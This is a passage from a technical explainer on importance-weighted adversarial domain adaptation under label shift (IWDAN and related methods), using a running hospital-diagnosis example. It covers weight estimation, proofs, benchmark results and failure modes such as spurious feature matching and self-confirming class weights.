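Here $\hat C$ and $\hat\mu$ are estimated from samples. This is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. For the clinic, the solution gives weights of 2 and 0, so the estimated disease rate is zero.

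If inversion gives non-negative weights, the program returns the same weights. The columns of $C$ add up to the source's class proportions, so any exact solution satisfies the second constraint. The program therefore also returns 37% for the target with the lower accuracy on healthy patients. Its constraints rule out impossible answers, but satisfying them does not show that GLS holds.

The program also returns weights when $C$ is not invertible, but they may be meaningless. For example, if the classifier labels everyone healthy, all weights that meet the constraints fit equally well. Lipton and colleagues therefore set every weight to 1 when the smallest singular value of $C$ falls below a chosen threshold.

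*Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* proposes another safeguard for small samples, penalising weights far from 1. The version that Garg and colleagues use minimises $\|\hat Cw-\hat\mu\|_2 + \gamma\|w-1\|_2$ over valid weights, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because neither norm is squared, the solution for the two hospitals jumps from the unpenalised weights of 1.6 and 0.4 to 1 for both when $\gamma$ passes 0.35.

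### The training algorithm

Algorithm 1 of Tachet des Combes and colleagues alternates between training the networks and estimating the weights. It uses two losses. The discriminator loss is DANN's, with each source patient's term multiplied by the weight of that patient's class:

$$\mathcal{L}_D^w = -\mathbb{E}_S\big[w_Y\log d(Z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_T\big[\log(1-d(Z))\big].$$

The classification loss gives every class the same total weight, however common it is in the source:

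$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[\frac{1}{k\,P_S(Y)}\,\log h_Y(Z)\right],$$

where $k$ is the number of classes and $h_Y(Z)$ is the predicted probability of the true class. With ten classes, each image of a digit that makes up 5% of the source counts twice, and each image of one that makes up 20% counts half. Training then goes as follows:

1. Set every class weight to 1.
2. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data), set $\hat C$ and $\hat\mu$ to zero.
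3. For each pair of source and target batches, adjust $d$ to lower $\mathcal{L}_D^w$, $h$ to lower $\mathcal{L}_C$, and $g$ to lower $\mathcal{L}_C$ and raise $\mathcal{L}_D^w$.
4. Add each source patient's predicted probabilities to the column of $\hat C$ for that patient's true class. Add each target patient's predicted probabilities to $\hat\mu$. A healthy source patient with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, adds 0.9 and 0.1 to the two entries of the "healthy" column.
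5. At the end of the epoch, divide both totals by the number of patients, and solve the quadratic program. The new weights are the average of its solution and the old weights. Return to step 2.

Averaging the solution with the old weights limits the effect of one bad estimate, but it also slows convergence to the true weights. If the program returned the true weights after every epoch at the two hospitals, the weights would go from $(1, 1)$ to $(1.3, 0.7)$, $(1.45, 0.55)$ and $(1.525, 0.475)$, halving the remaining error each time. Tachet des Combes and colleagues used this equal split in all their experiments for simplicity.

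The networks change during an epoch, so $\hat C$ and $\hat\mu$ mix predictions from many versions of the classifier. This does no harm under GLS. The weight equation is linear, so if it holds for every version with the same weights, it also holds for the average.

A more serious problem is that the weights all start at 1, so the discriminator loss in the first epoch is exactly DANN's, which pushes 300 in every 1,000 target patients towards the wrong diagnosis. The algorithm relies on the first epoch ending before this has gone far. If the features already matched the unweighted source completely by then, the equation would return weights of 1 again, and the next epoch would use the same loss.

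Estimating $\hat C$ from the training batches adds another bias. Lipton and colleagues train the classifier on half of the source data and estimate $C$ from the other half. They suggest that using the same data for both may be worthwhile with large samples, despite a small bias that they could not quantify. The bias can be calculated for a network that memorises its training data, making no errors on the training patients but keeping its usual accuracy on new ones. In that case, $\hat C$ has 0.5 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, so the estimated disease rate is just the flag rate, 24% instead of 20%. Garg and colleagues avoid this bias by using held-out source data.

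In the digit task with the reduced USPS as the source and MNIST as the target, the estimated weights moved closer to the true ones during training but did not reach them. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that a different averaging rule or update frequency might improve the results.

### Why the weighted loss matches the reweighted source

The weighted discriminator loss has the same relation to the reweighted source as DANN's loss has to the ordinary source. To prove this, write the expectation over source patients as a sum over classes:

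$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[w_Y\log d(Z)\big] = \sum_y w_yP_S(y)\int p_S(z\mid y)\log d(z)\,dz = \int p_S^w(z)\log d(z)\,dz.$$

The constraint $\sum_y w_yP_S(y)=1$ ensures that $p_S^w$ is a probability density. The loss is now

$$\mathcal{L}_D^w = -\int\Big[p_S^w(z)\log d(z) + p_T(z)\log\big(1-d(z)\big)\Big]dz.$$

For fixed features, the discriminator can choose its output separately at every $z$. Setting the derivative with respect to $d(z)$ to zero gives

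$$\frac{p_S^w(z)}{d(z)} = \frac{p_T(z)}{1-d(z)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d^*(z) = \frac{p_S^w(z)}{p_S^w(z)+p_T(z)}.$$

Let $m = (p_S^w+p_T)/2$. Then $\log d^* = \log(p_S^w/m) - \log 2$ and $\log(1-d^*) = \log(p_T/m) - \log 2$. Substituting these into the loss gives

$$\min_d \mathcal{L}_D^w = \log 4 - D_{KL}(p_S^w\,\|\,m) - D_{KL}(p_T\,\|\,m) = \log 4 - 2D_{JS}(p_S^w\,\|\,p_T).$$

The feature extractor raises this loss, so it lowers the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the reweighted source and the target. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, which is the condition in Lemma 3.1.

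The proof follows the argument in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which compares real data with the output of a network that generates artificial data. It assumes the best possible discriminator, an idealisation that *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) also points out. Practical algorithms only approximate this discriminator, which they try to learn by gradient descent on small batches, as *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) describes. Any weaker discriminator has a higher loss, which makes the features look better matched than they are. The divergence therefore may not be zero even when the discriminator does no better than guessing.

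The result also holds for any weights the algorithm uses, even wrong ones. With the estimate of 37%, the features are trained to match a source that is 37% diseased, while 20% of target patients have the disease. If the match were complete, the earlier total variation bound implies that the error rates on the reweighted source and the target would add up to at least 17%. This is better than the 30% under DANN, but a complete match would still force errors because the class proportions differ.

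### What the classification loss leaves out

Tachet des Combes and colleagues chose the class-balanced loss to lower the worst-class error, which controls the joint error under GLS. But the loss is an average over classes, so it does not specifically target the worst one. A classifier that misdiagnoses 10% of healthy and 20% of diseased patients has the same average class error as one that misdiagnoses 15% of each, but Theorem 3.2 bounds their joint errors by 40% and 30%, respectively. With $k$ classes, the worst-class error is at most $k$ times the average. This bound is useful for two classes, but with the 65 classes of Office-Home, an average of 1% allows an error of 65% on one class.

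The classification loss does not contain the estimated class weights, so a bad estimate affects the classifier only through the features. The disadvantage is that the classifier learns to treat all classes as equally common. In the earlier example with normal, borderline and abnormal features, it would flag borderline patients, although most of those at the target hospital are healthy.

To fix this after training, Garg and colleagues apply the usual label shift correction to the predicted probabilities. Because training balanced the classes, the weights are the estimated target proportions. For a borderline patient, the correction lowers the predicted probability of disease from 0.714 to 0.385, so the classifier no longer flags the patient. The correction requires well-calibrated probabilities, although estimating the proportions does not.

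Garg and colleagues also apply this correction, but they handle class proportions differently during training. They resample the source so that every class is equally common, and the target so that every *predicted* class is equally common. Any adaptation method can then train on the two samples. This needs no class weights until the final correction, but how well it balances the target depends on the predictions. At the target hospital, two thirds of flagged patients and about 5% of unflagged patients are diseased, so a target sample drawn half from each group is 36% diseased. Resampling therefore reduces the difference between the source and target from 30 percentage points to 14.

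### Three algorithms and their oracle versions

Tachet des Combes and colleagues apply the class weights to three existing methods. Importance-weighted DANN, or IWDAN, is Algorithm 1, described above. IWCDAN applies the weights to CDAN in the same way. With the true weights, the "diseased" block of the discriminator's input is non-zero for 20% of the reweighted source, and also for 20% of the target when the diagnoses are correct.

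IWJAN modifies the joint adaptation network (JAN), which has no discriminator. JAN compares the two domains with a kernel, a function $\kappa$ that measures how similar two patients' features are. It uses features from several layers of the network and multiplies the similarities from the different layers. The difference between the domains is the average similarity of two source patients plus that of two target patients, minus twice the average similarity of a source and a target patient. Class weights enter wherever a source patient does:

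$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_Yw_{Y'}\,\kappa(Z_S,Z_S')\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\kappa(Z_T,Z_T')\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[w_Y\,\kappa(Z_S,Z_T)\big],$$

where $Y$ and $Y'$ are the classes of the source patients with features $Z_S$ and $Z_S'$. Suppose that $\kappa$ is 1 for two patients with the same diagnosis and 0 otherwise. Without weights, the three terms for the two hospitals are 0.5, 0.68 and 1.0, so the difference is $0.5 + 0.68 - 1.0 = 0.18$ even though the features are perfect. With the true weights they are 0.68, 0.68 and 1.36, and the difference is zero. IWJAN estimates its weights in the same way as the other two algorithms, but its classification loss is not the class-balanced one.

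Each algorithm also has an oracle version, marked by "-O", as in IWDAN-O. It uses the true class weights, calculated from target labels, from the start of training. A real hospital could not run this version because it would not have those labels, but the comparison helps identify the source of errors. If IWDAN does much worse than IWDAN-O, poor weight estimates are probably the cause. Any errors that remain in IWDAN-O must come from something else.

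Estimating the weights adds little computation or memory to training, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues present this as a reason to add the estimation to other methods that align features. The networks already compute the predictions the algorithm needs. The only extra memory is for one confusion matrix and one vector of frequencies, which for Office-Home contain 4,225 and 65 numbers. Once per epoch, rather than at every training step, the algorithm solves a quadratic program whose size depends only on the number of classes.

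## How well importance-weighted alignment has performed

In the original 2020 experiments, class weights improved all three methods they were added to, most when class proportions differed strongly between domains. Later tests by other groups found much smaller gains, and on some graph data IWDAN did worse than a network with no adaptation. The studies also chose their final models differently, which matters a great deal when the target domain has no labels.

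### One hundred digit tasks

Tachet des Combes and colleagues created 100 MNIST-to-USPS adaptation tasks to see how the benefit depends on the change in class proportions. They drew 50 random lists of ten fractions between 0.1 and 1, one per digit, and kept that share of each digit's images. They used each list for two tasks, reducing the source data in one and the target data in the other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the source and target class proportions ranged from about 0.006 to 0.095, so the two hospitals, at 0.051, would fall near the middle.

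IWDAN was more accurate than DANN on all 100 tasks, with a mean gain of 6.55 percentage points. IWCDAN was more accurate than CDAN on 94 of them, with a mean gain of 2.25 points. The gains grew with the divergence because the accuracy of DANN and CDAN fell sharply while that of the weighted versions stayed fairly steady. Weighting helped CDAN less, possibly because its discriminator already compares the features partly class by class.

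The link between the gain and the size of the shift is good evidence that the weights address the problem they are meant to solve. But all 100 tasks use the same two collections of digits, so they are far from 100 independent tests. The design also suits the method, because discarding images at random changes how common a digit is without changing what it looks like. A hospital with fewer diseased patients, by contrast, may also see them at an earlier stage.

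### Four standard benchmarks

The other experiments cover 21 tasks. Two are between MNIST and USPS, six come from Office-31 and twelve from Office-Home. The last is VisDA, which has 12 classes, with computer renderings of objects as the source domain and photographs as the target domain.

On the original datasets, where class proportions differ little between domains, the gains were modest. IWDAN raised DANN's accuracy from 93.15% to 94.90% on digits, from 61.88% to 63.52% on VisDA, from 82.74% to 83.90% on Office-31, and from 59.62% to 62.27% on Office-Home. IWCDAN beat CDAN by 0.07 to 1.07 points, and IWJAN beat JAN by 0.19 to 0.58 points.

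Tachet des Combes and colleagues then made the shift larger by keeping only 30% of the source images in the first half of the classes. The table gives target accuracy (%) on these reduced versions, averaged over five training runs and all tasks in each benchmark. The researchers did not run JAN on digits.

| Method | Digits | VisDA | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.67 | 49.02 | 75.72 | 51.34 |
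| DANN | 83.24 | 52.85 | 76.17 | 51.83 |
| IWDAN | 92.54 | 60.18 | 82.60 | 57.61 |
| IWDAN-O (true weights) | 94.46 | 62.10 | 84.41 | 60.87 |
| CDAN | 88.23 | 60.19 | 81.62 | 56.25 |
| IWCDAN | 93.22 | 65.83 | 83.88 | 61.24 |
| IWCDAN-O (true weights) | 94.81 | 66.85 | 85.47 | 63.73 |
| JAN | – | 50.64 | 78.21 | 53.94 |
| IWJAN | – | 57.12 | 82.61 | 55.89 |
| IWJAN-O (true weights) | – | 61.30 | 86.24 | 57.36 |

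Having fewer source images explains little of DANN's decline on digits and VisDA. On digits, the network without adaptation lost 1.5 points when the source shrank, while DANN lost 9.9. On VisDA, the network without adaptation improved slightly, while DANN lost 9.0 points. On the two Office benchmarks, DANN was only about half a point better than no adaptation under the imbalance.

With the true weights, IWDAN-O recovered all the accuracy DANN had lost on the reduced datasets and slightly exceeded DANN's accuracy on the originals. It still misclassified 38% of VisDA's target images and 39% of Office-Home's, so mismatched class proportions are only part of what makes these benchmarks difficult.

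Estimated weights can also reduce accuracy. IWJAN was less accurate than JAN in all five runs on two of the six original Office-31 tasks and on one Office-Home task. The oracle version had a higher average accuracy than JAN on all three tasks, which suggests that poor weight estimates were the cause.

### Which of the two losses matters

IWDAN modifies DANN by adding class weights to the discriminator loss and balancing the classes in the classification loss. Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested each change separately on the digit tasks, using the true weights. The figures below are for the reduced versions of these tasks.

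| Change | Added to DANN | Added to CDAN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.24 | 88.23 |
| Balanced classification loss | 84.52 | 91.01 |
| Weighted discriminator loss | 94.41 | 93.18 |
| Both | 94.46 | 94.81 |

For DANN, the weighted discriminator loss alone gave 11.17 of the 11.22 points gained. The theory predicts this, because the unweighted discriminator loss is the term that favours wrong diagnoses. For CDAN, the balanced classification loss alone gave 2.78 points and the weighted discriminator loss alone gave 4.95, out of a total gain of 6.58.

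Repeating the experiment with estimated weights produced the same pattern and gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. The balanced classification loss does not contain the class weights, so adding it alone should give the same accuracy in both experiments, but the published averages differ by up to 0.35 points. IWCDAN's gains of 0.18 points on the original digits and 0.07 on Office-31 are smaller than that, so they are weak evidence of improvement.

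### The cost of wrong weights

On the four reduced benchmarks, IWDAN achieved 64% to 83% of the improvement that the true weights gave. The share was lowest on Office-Home, which has the most classes. IWJAN achieved only 55% to 61%.

For the task from reduced USPS to MNIST, the estimated weights can be compared with the true ones. Setting every weight to 1, which assumes no change in the class proportions, gives a Euclidean distance of 2.16 from the true weights. Estimates from IWDAN's predictions were 0.38 away and those from DANN's were 1.15 away. Estimates from the network without adaptation were 2.31 away, which is worse than assuming no change. As an example of the circularity described earlier, that network mistook many other digits for 4s, so its estimated weight for 4 was 4.21 instead of 2.16.

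IWDAN's largest remaining error on this task was classifying 7s as 9s. It did this with 11% of the 7s and classified 82% correctly. DANN made other errors but classified 94% of the 7s correctly. With the true weights, IWDAN classified 93% of the 7s correctly and only 2% as 9s.

Errors in the estimated weights may explain this. IWDAN gave 7 a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.70, and 9 a weight of 0.78 instead of 0.66. The reweighted source therefore had too few 7s and too many 9s, and the target features could match it better if some 7s looked like 9s. The classifier would then predict too few 7s, which would keep the estimated weight of 7 too low. Digit 3 shows a similar pattern, with a weight of 1.96 instead of 2.24 and 9% of its images classified as 5s. Tachet des Combes and colleagues note that the errors in weights and predictions tend to affect the same digits, but this does not establish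 which came first.

### Choosing a model without target labels

All these accuracies are the best that each method reached during training, and picking the best epoch requires target labels. Picking it also inflates the scores, even if true accuracy never peaks during training. Suppose the target hospital saves 50 versions of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 88%, and tests each on a different sample of 1,000 labelled patients. The highest of the 50 scores would be about 90.3% on average, just by chance. If every version is tested on the same patients, the scores rise and fall together and the inflation is smaller.

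Tachet des Combes and colleagues chose the best epoch to be fair to DANN, whose accuracy declines as training continues. On the reduced digits, where IWDAN improved steadily, this choice probably helps DANN more, so a fixed stopping point might have shown a larger gain for IWDAN. The comparison between the methods is therefore more trustworthy than the accuracies. They also kept the default settings of the original DANN, CDAN and JAN code and did no tuning, which removes one possible source of bias towards the weighted versions.

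Garg and colleagues compared stopping training at the best accuracy on held-out source data with stopping at the best accuracy on the target, which requires target labels. Using target labels added about 2 points on images and about 8 on tabular data. For both, the difference grew as the source and target class proportions moved further apart, so it was largest in the cases class weights are meant for.

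Recent medical results show the same difficulty. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained over 80,000 models on brain MRI scans, chest X-rays and retinal images, using ten adaptation methods that included DANN and CDAN but not their weighted versions. They then tried 13 ways of choosing a model without target labels. They scored models by averaging accuracy on diseased patients with accuracy on healthy patients.

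Training usually produced at least one good model. Across eleven source-target pairs, the best model averaged 84.5%, compared with 87.5% for training on labelled target data. Selecting a model without target labels lowered the average by 6.4 points, even though Xiong and colleagues used target labels to pick the most successful selection method for each pair. A hospital without target labels could not do that, so it should expect a larger drop.

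Choosing models by their source error can erase the apparent benefit of adaptation. For one pair of Alzheimer's disease datasets, DANN's best model scored 90.0% and the best model without adaptation scored 88.2%. When Xiong and colleagues chose both models by source error instead, the scores were 81.8% and 81.2%, with a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points across repetitions.

Several of their pairs also have large changes in disease rate, including one where it falls from 48% to 16%, close to the running example. The largest loss from choosing without labels, 10.6 points, occurred on chest X-rays where the share with pneumonia rose from 23% to 73%. The patients' ages also changed, so the change in class proportions may not have caused the loss.

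### A large independent comparison

The most direct outside test of IWDAN and IWCDAN is Garg and colleagues' benchmark of 560 source-target pairs. They left the source unchanged and varied the target's class proportions at five levels, from no added shift to severe shift. They chose settings and stopping points without target labels.

The table gives target accuracy in percent, averaged over all five levels. "Corrected" means adjusting the final probabilities for the estimated target proportions. "Balanced" means also resampling the data during training, as described earlier.

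| Data | No adaptation | DANN | IWDAN | CDAN | IWCDAN | No adaptation, corrected | DANN, balanced and corrected | CDAN, balanced and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (11 datasets) | 68.9 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 69.0 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| Income from census data | 77.4 | 77.2 | 77.4 | 78.2 | 78.4 | 80.0 | 79.4 | 80.4 |
| Hospital readmission | 57.6 | 56.4 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 59.9 |
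| Toxic comments | 86.9 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 87.2 | 89.1 | 88.8 | 88.9 |

Adding class weights to the alignment made almost no difference on average. Across eleven image datasets, IWDAN was better than DANN on seven and worse on four, and IWCDAN was better than CDAN on five and worse on six. On Office-Home and VisDA, which the 2020 paper also used, no change exceeded 0.3 points. On Camelyon, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from different hospitals, DANN raised accuracy from 77.0% to 86.7%, and adding the weights lowered it to 85.9%.

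These averages understate how much the weights help under large shifts, because they include pairs with mild or no shift. Garg and colleagues report that the weighted versions improved on DANN and CDAN but often performed worse than a network without adaptation under severe shifts.

The simpler corrections did better. On the census, readmission and comment data, a network trained only on the source and corrected at the end beat both IWDAN and IWCDAN by about 1.6 to 2.7 points. It needs no discriminator and no repeated weight estimates during training. On images, the final correction alone added almost nothing, while alignment added about two points. Balancing and correcting then added about one more point to both DANN and CDAN, and raised DANN to 88.8% on Camelyon.

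The reason the weights did so little here is not settled. Garg and colleagues point to earlier findings that importance weights have little effect on very large networks trained for a long time. Such a network can classify every training case correctly however that case is weighted, so the weights stop influencing the result. This explanation fits the classification loss better than the discriminator loss, the source of most of IWDAN's gain in 2020. Garg and colleagues also describe a version of IWDAN that multiplies the classification loss by the estimated weights instead of balancing the classes, so a bad estimate affects the classifier directly. The bias from estimating weights on the training data, discussed earlier, may also contribute.

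### When the features of each class change

Graph data are a harder test. In a citation graph, for example, each paper is a node and each citation is a link. A graph network computes a paper's features partly from the papers it is linked to. If papers in the same field cite different fields in different countries, their features differ even if the papers themselves are alike. GLS then does not hold for these features, and class weights cannot correct for this.

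*Pairwise Alignment Improves Graph Domain Adaptation* (2024) tested DANN and IWDAN on two such problems. One was to predict the venue where a paper was published, with training and test papers from different countries. IWDAN beat a network without adaptation on six of ten country pairs, but its average accuracy was slightly lower (21.6% versus 22.1%). DANN averaged 21.9%. The paper's proposed method, which weights the links as well as the classes, averaged about 36%.

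The other problem was to distinguish particles from the main collision in a physics experiment from those of simultaneous collisions. The score was F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. IWDAN did worse than no adaptation on six of eight tasks. When the average number of simultaneous collisions rose from 10 to 50, IWDAN scored 26.5, compared with 48.4 for DANN, the same method without class weights, and 48.7 for no adaptation.

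The class proportions did change in these data, so the weights had something to correct. *Structural Alignment Improves Graph Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports total variation distances of 0.15 to 0.39 for the citation graphs and 0.03 to 0.30 for the particle data, and the figure for the two hospitals is 0.30. The results were more likely poor because the features of each class also differed, which makes the estimated weights unreliable.

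Methods that align domains without weights can still do well on graphs. In *Learning Adaptive Distribution Alignment with Neural Characteristic Function for Graph Domain Adaptation* (2026), the adversarial method UDAGCN beat an ordinary graph network by 7.5 to 11 points on all eight citation and blog tasks shown. UDAGCN also changes the network's architecture, so alignment may not account for all of the gain.

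At the opposite extreme, only the label distribution changes and adaptation is unnecessary. *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (2026) describes a network that estimates the energy of events from detector signals. The detector behaved identically in both domains, and only the mix of energies differed. Without adaptation, the predictions were about as good as when the two domains matched. Unweighted adversarial training made them worse.

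Weights have a clearer role when the target lacks some source classes, because the correct weight for those classes is zero. *Partial Domain Adaptation via Importance Sampling-based Shift Correction* (2025) reports that two earlier adversarial methods, PADA and ETN, significantly improved accuracy on Office-Home in this setting by reweighting according to the label distribution and selecting source samples. These methods differ from IWDAN, but they address an extreme case of the same mismatch in class proportions.

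### Large pretrained encoders

The 2020 experiments used small digit networks and ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time. Many medical systems now start from much larger encoders pretrained on huge collections of scans. Better initial features could make the importance weights more accurate from the first epoch, or leave less mismatch for alignment to correct.

Recent work on such encoders still uses alignment without class weights. *Unsupervised Adaptation of 3D CT Foundation Models for 3D CBCT Segmentation* (2026) adapts models trained on CT scans to another type of CT by matching the distributions of the pooled source and target features. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) includes DANN in its tests on chest X-rays from different institutions. It does not use target labels for early stopping, and it tracks training from start to finish to expose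 instability, which the best-epoch scores from 2020 could not show. Neither study tests whether IWDAN's advantage on older networks also holds for these encoders.

Choosing among pretrained encoders may be easier than choosing a training epoch. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models for use at another hospital without any target labels. In the best case, the rank correlation with their true order was 0.943, which means the method swapped two adjacent models and placed the other four correctly. But six different encoders can differ far more in accuracy than successive versions of one network, so this result may not extend to deciding when to stop adversarial training.

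## How training can match the domains while misaligning the classes

A hospital that trains IWDAN without target labels can check whether the model makes few errors on source patients, whether the discriminator does no better than guessing, and whether the class weights have stopped changing. Even if all three are true, GLS may not hold, so the hospital can't assume that its source error rates for each class carry over to the target.

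By Lemma 3.1, GLS implies that the target features have the same distribution as the source features reweighted by the true class weights. This match does not imply GLS, because the features can match overall while the features of each class do not, in which case the match is spurious. The signs of success do not guarantee even this match, because the discriminator may be too weak to find a remaining difference, or the weights may be wrong.

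### Errors that cancel in the totals

Suppose there are 100 target patients, 80 healthy and 20 diseased, scanned on a new scanner. Suppose also that the network places all 20 diseased patients in the cluster of healthy source patients, and 20 of the healthy patients in the cluster of diseased source patients. Within each cluster, the target and source features have the same distribution.

| Feature cluster | Reweighted source | Target |
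|---|---|---|
| "Healthy" | 80 healthy | 60 healthy, 20 diseased |
| "Diseased" | 20 diseased | 20 healthy |

The classifier makes no errors on the source. The clusters hold 80 and 20 patients in both columns, so the best discriminator does no better than chance, and its loss is 1.386. The estimated weights are $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ and $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, which are exactly right. But on the target, the classifier misses every diseased patient, and the 20 patients it flags as diseased are all healthy. Its target error is 40%, twice the error of calling everyone healthy.

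With the true weights, training favours the correct diagnoses over DANN's solution, which misplaces 300 healthy patients in every 1,000, but only because those errors change the totals. If the network exchanges $s$ diseased patients for $s$ healthy ones, the totals stay the same, so the training loss is the same for every $s$ from 0 to 20, while the target error rises from 0% to 40%. Oracle weights do not help, because the weights are already correct. CDAN's discriminator cannot detect the exchange either, because each misplaced patient gets the same prediction as the source patients with the same features.

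When the network exchanges patients between two classes, it can take no more from each class than the smaller class contains. If the domains match completely under the true weights and the source error is zero, the target error is therefore at most twice the smaller class's share. If the classes are equally common, this limit is 100%, and the network can swap them completely.

Such an exchange is impossible if the scans of each class have the same distribution at both hospitals, because every function of the scan then satisfies GLS. The risk is greatest when the source and target scans do not overlap at all. In *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) point out that a feature extractor of unlimited capacity can then transform the target inputs arbitrarily to match the source features. Real networks are more restricted and often give similar images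 similar features. Even so, when Shu and colleagues matched features at sufficiently deep layers, a low source error and a small feature divergence did not ensure high target accuracy.

The confusion rates that Tachet des Combes and colleagues published for the task from reduced USPS to MNIST show roughly how much real error cancels in the class totals. Errors change a digit's total only if the number of images wrongly assigned to that digit differs from the number of its own images assigned elsewhere. The total variation distance between predicted and true class proportions measures the error that does not cancel. The table gives percentages of all target images, with the ten digits weighted equally.

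| Method | Target error | Part that changes the totals | Part that cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 26.21 | 15.44 | 10.77 |
| DANN | 13.74 | 8.82 | 4.92 |
| IWDAN | 6.11 | 2.65 | 3.46 |
| IWDAN-O (true weights) | 3.71 | 0.78 | 2.93 |

Compared with DANN, using the true weights removed about nine tenths of the errors that change the totals but only two fifths of those that cancel, as expected if the weights act through the totals. But not all cancelling errors indicate a spurious match, because any imperfect classifier confuses some digits in both directions.

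### Wrong weights that confirm themselves

The weights stayed correct in the exchange above, but training can also settle on incorrect weights, as Lemma 3.3 of the 2020 paper shows. If the source error is zero and the target features match the source features reweighted by some $\tilde w$, then solving the weight equation gives $\tilde w$, whether or not these are the true weights.

If the classifier makes no source errors, the confusion matrix $C$ has the source class proportions on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Because the features match, the predictions match too, and the target's share of predicted class $y$ is $\mu_y = \tilde w_y P_S(y)$. Solving $\mu = Cw$ means dividing $\mu_y$ by $P_S(y)$, which gives $\tilde w_y$ again. The quadratic program returns the same weights, and averaging them with the old ones leaves them unchanged.

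Algorithm 1 can get stuck in this way at its starting weights of 1, or at any other disease rate. The table lists some of these stable outcomes for the target hospital, whose true disease rate is 20%.

| Disease rate implied by the weights | Weights (healthy, diseased) | Lowest possible target error | Highest possible target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6, 0.4 | 0% | 40% |
| 37% | 1.26, 0.74 | 17% | 57% |
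| 50% | 1, 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 80% | 0.4, 1.6 | 60% | 100% |

In every row, the source error is zero, the discriminator does no better than chance, and the weights no longer change. The lowest target error equals the difference between the implied and true disease rates. The highest occurs when the network also places every diseased patient among the healthy ones.

In the last row, which is the worst case, the network has swapped the two classes completely. Training with the true weights would penalise this swap, because 80% of the target would look diseased but only 20% of the reweighted source would. Training with estimated weights does not penalise it, because those weights adjust to the swap. A hospital that knows its disease rate is about 20% could reject the other three rows, but it could not tell where between 0% and 40% its error lies.

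Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift*, warn that the data may not identify a single answer when the representation and the weights are learned together, especially when there are few source domains. The table is an example with one source domain.

The digit experiments show that estimated weights can drift towards self-confirming values. Tachet des Combes and colleagues found that the weights estimated from DANN's predictions first moved towards the true weights, then back towards 1 as DANN matched the features to the unweighted source. They stopped short of 1 because the learning rate had decayed to zero.

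### Why the estimates often improve anyway

IWDAN's estimates on the digits improved steadily, although the algorithm also starts with weights of 1. Tachet des Combes and colleagues offer a partial explanation in Lemma B.1. Let $w^*_y$ be the true weight of class $y$ and $\tilde w_y$ the current one, and suppose the source error is zero. The new estimate $w_y$ satisfies

$$|w_y - w^*_y| \le |\tilde w_y - w^*_y|$$

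if the target's share of predicted class $y$ lies between $\tilde w_yP_S(y)$ and $P_T(y)$. The first of these is the share that complete matching would produce, and the second is the true share. Dividing all three shares by $P_S(y)$ proves the result, because it places the new estimate between the current weight and the true one.

Suppose the first epoch at the target hospital ends before alignment is complete, and the classifier flags 30% of patients, which is between the true 20% and the 50% that complete matching would produce. The new weight estimate for the diseased class is $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$, and averaging it with the old weight of 1 gives 0.8. The reweighted source is 40% diseased, so the next epoch pushes the features towards a disease rate closer to the true 20%.

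The outcome depends on how complete the matching is at each update. Suppose the classifier always flags a share one third of the way from the true rate to the reweighted source's rate. The reweighted source's rate then falls from 50% to 40%, 33% and 29%, and eventually approaches 20%. If the share is instead nine tenths of the way, the reweighted source's rate is still 38% after ten updates. With complete matching, it stays at 50%. The estimates can therefore improve while matching is incomplete, but they stop improving once it is complete, even if they are still wrong.

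Tachet des Combes and colleagues observed that the condition held for most digits but not all early in training, when the classifier usually predicts one class far more often than the others. Their published weights suggest that these exceptions had a lasting effect. If the condition held at every update, a weight that starts at 1 could approach its true value but never cross it. IWDAN's weight for the digit 4 reached 2.31, above the true 2.16, and its weight for 7 fell below the true value. The condition must have failed for both digits at some point, unless the cause was errors on the source, which the lemma assumes do not occur.

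The lemma does not explain why predictions should lie in the required range. Tachet des Combes and colleagues write that they do not fully understand how the weights evolve. They suspect the behaviour comes from regularities in the data, properties of deep networks and their interaction with gradient descent. They also acknowledge that the range condition is related to successful adaptation, so the lemma partly assumes what it is meant to explain.

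The weights can be accurate even when the network puts patients in the wrong classes. If it assigns 20 diseased patients to the healthy class and 20 healthy patients to the diseased class, the predicted disease rate still equals the true one. The condition in Lemma B.1 then holds and the weights are perfect, but the target error is 40%.

### A perfect match with every target diagnosis wrong

Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which a complete swap results from a very simple representation. In medical terms, each patient has one measurement $x$:

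- At the source, $x$ is uniform between −1 and 0, and patients above −0.5 are diseased.
- At the target, $x$ is uniform between 1 and 2, and patients below 1.5 are diseased.

A single rule diagnoses everyone correctly: a patient is diseased if $x$ is between −0.5 and 1.5. But suppose the representation is

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & \text{if } x \le 0,\\ x-1 & \text{if } x > 0.\end{cases}$$

This shifts both sets of measurements onto the interval from 0 to 1, where both are uniform, so the features match perfectly. The diseased source patients are now above 0.5 and the diseased target patients below it. A diseased source patient with $x=-0.25$ and a healthy target patient with $x=1.75$, for instance, both have the feature 0.75. Whatever the classifier predicts for this value is right at one hospital and wrong at the other. The same is true of every other value, so

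$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T = 1.$$

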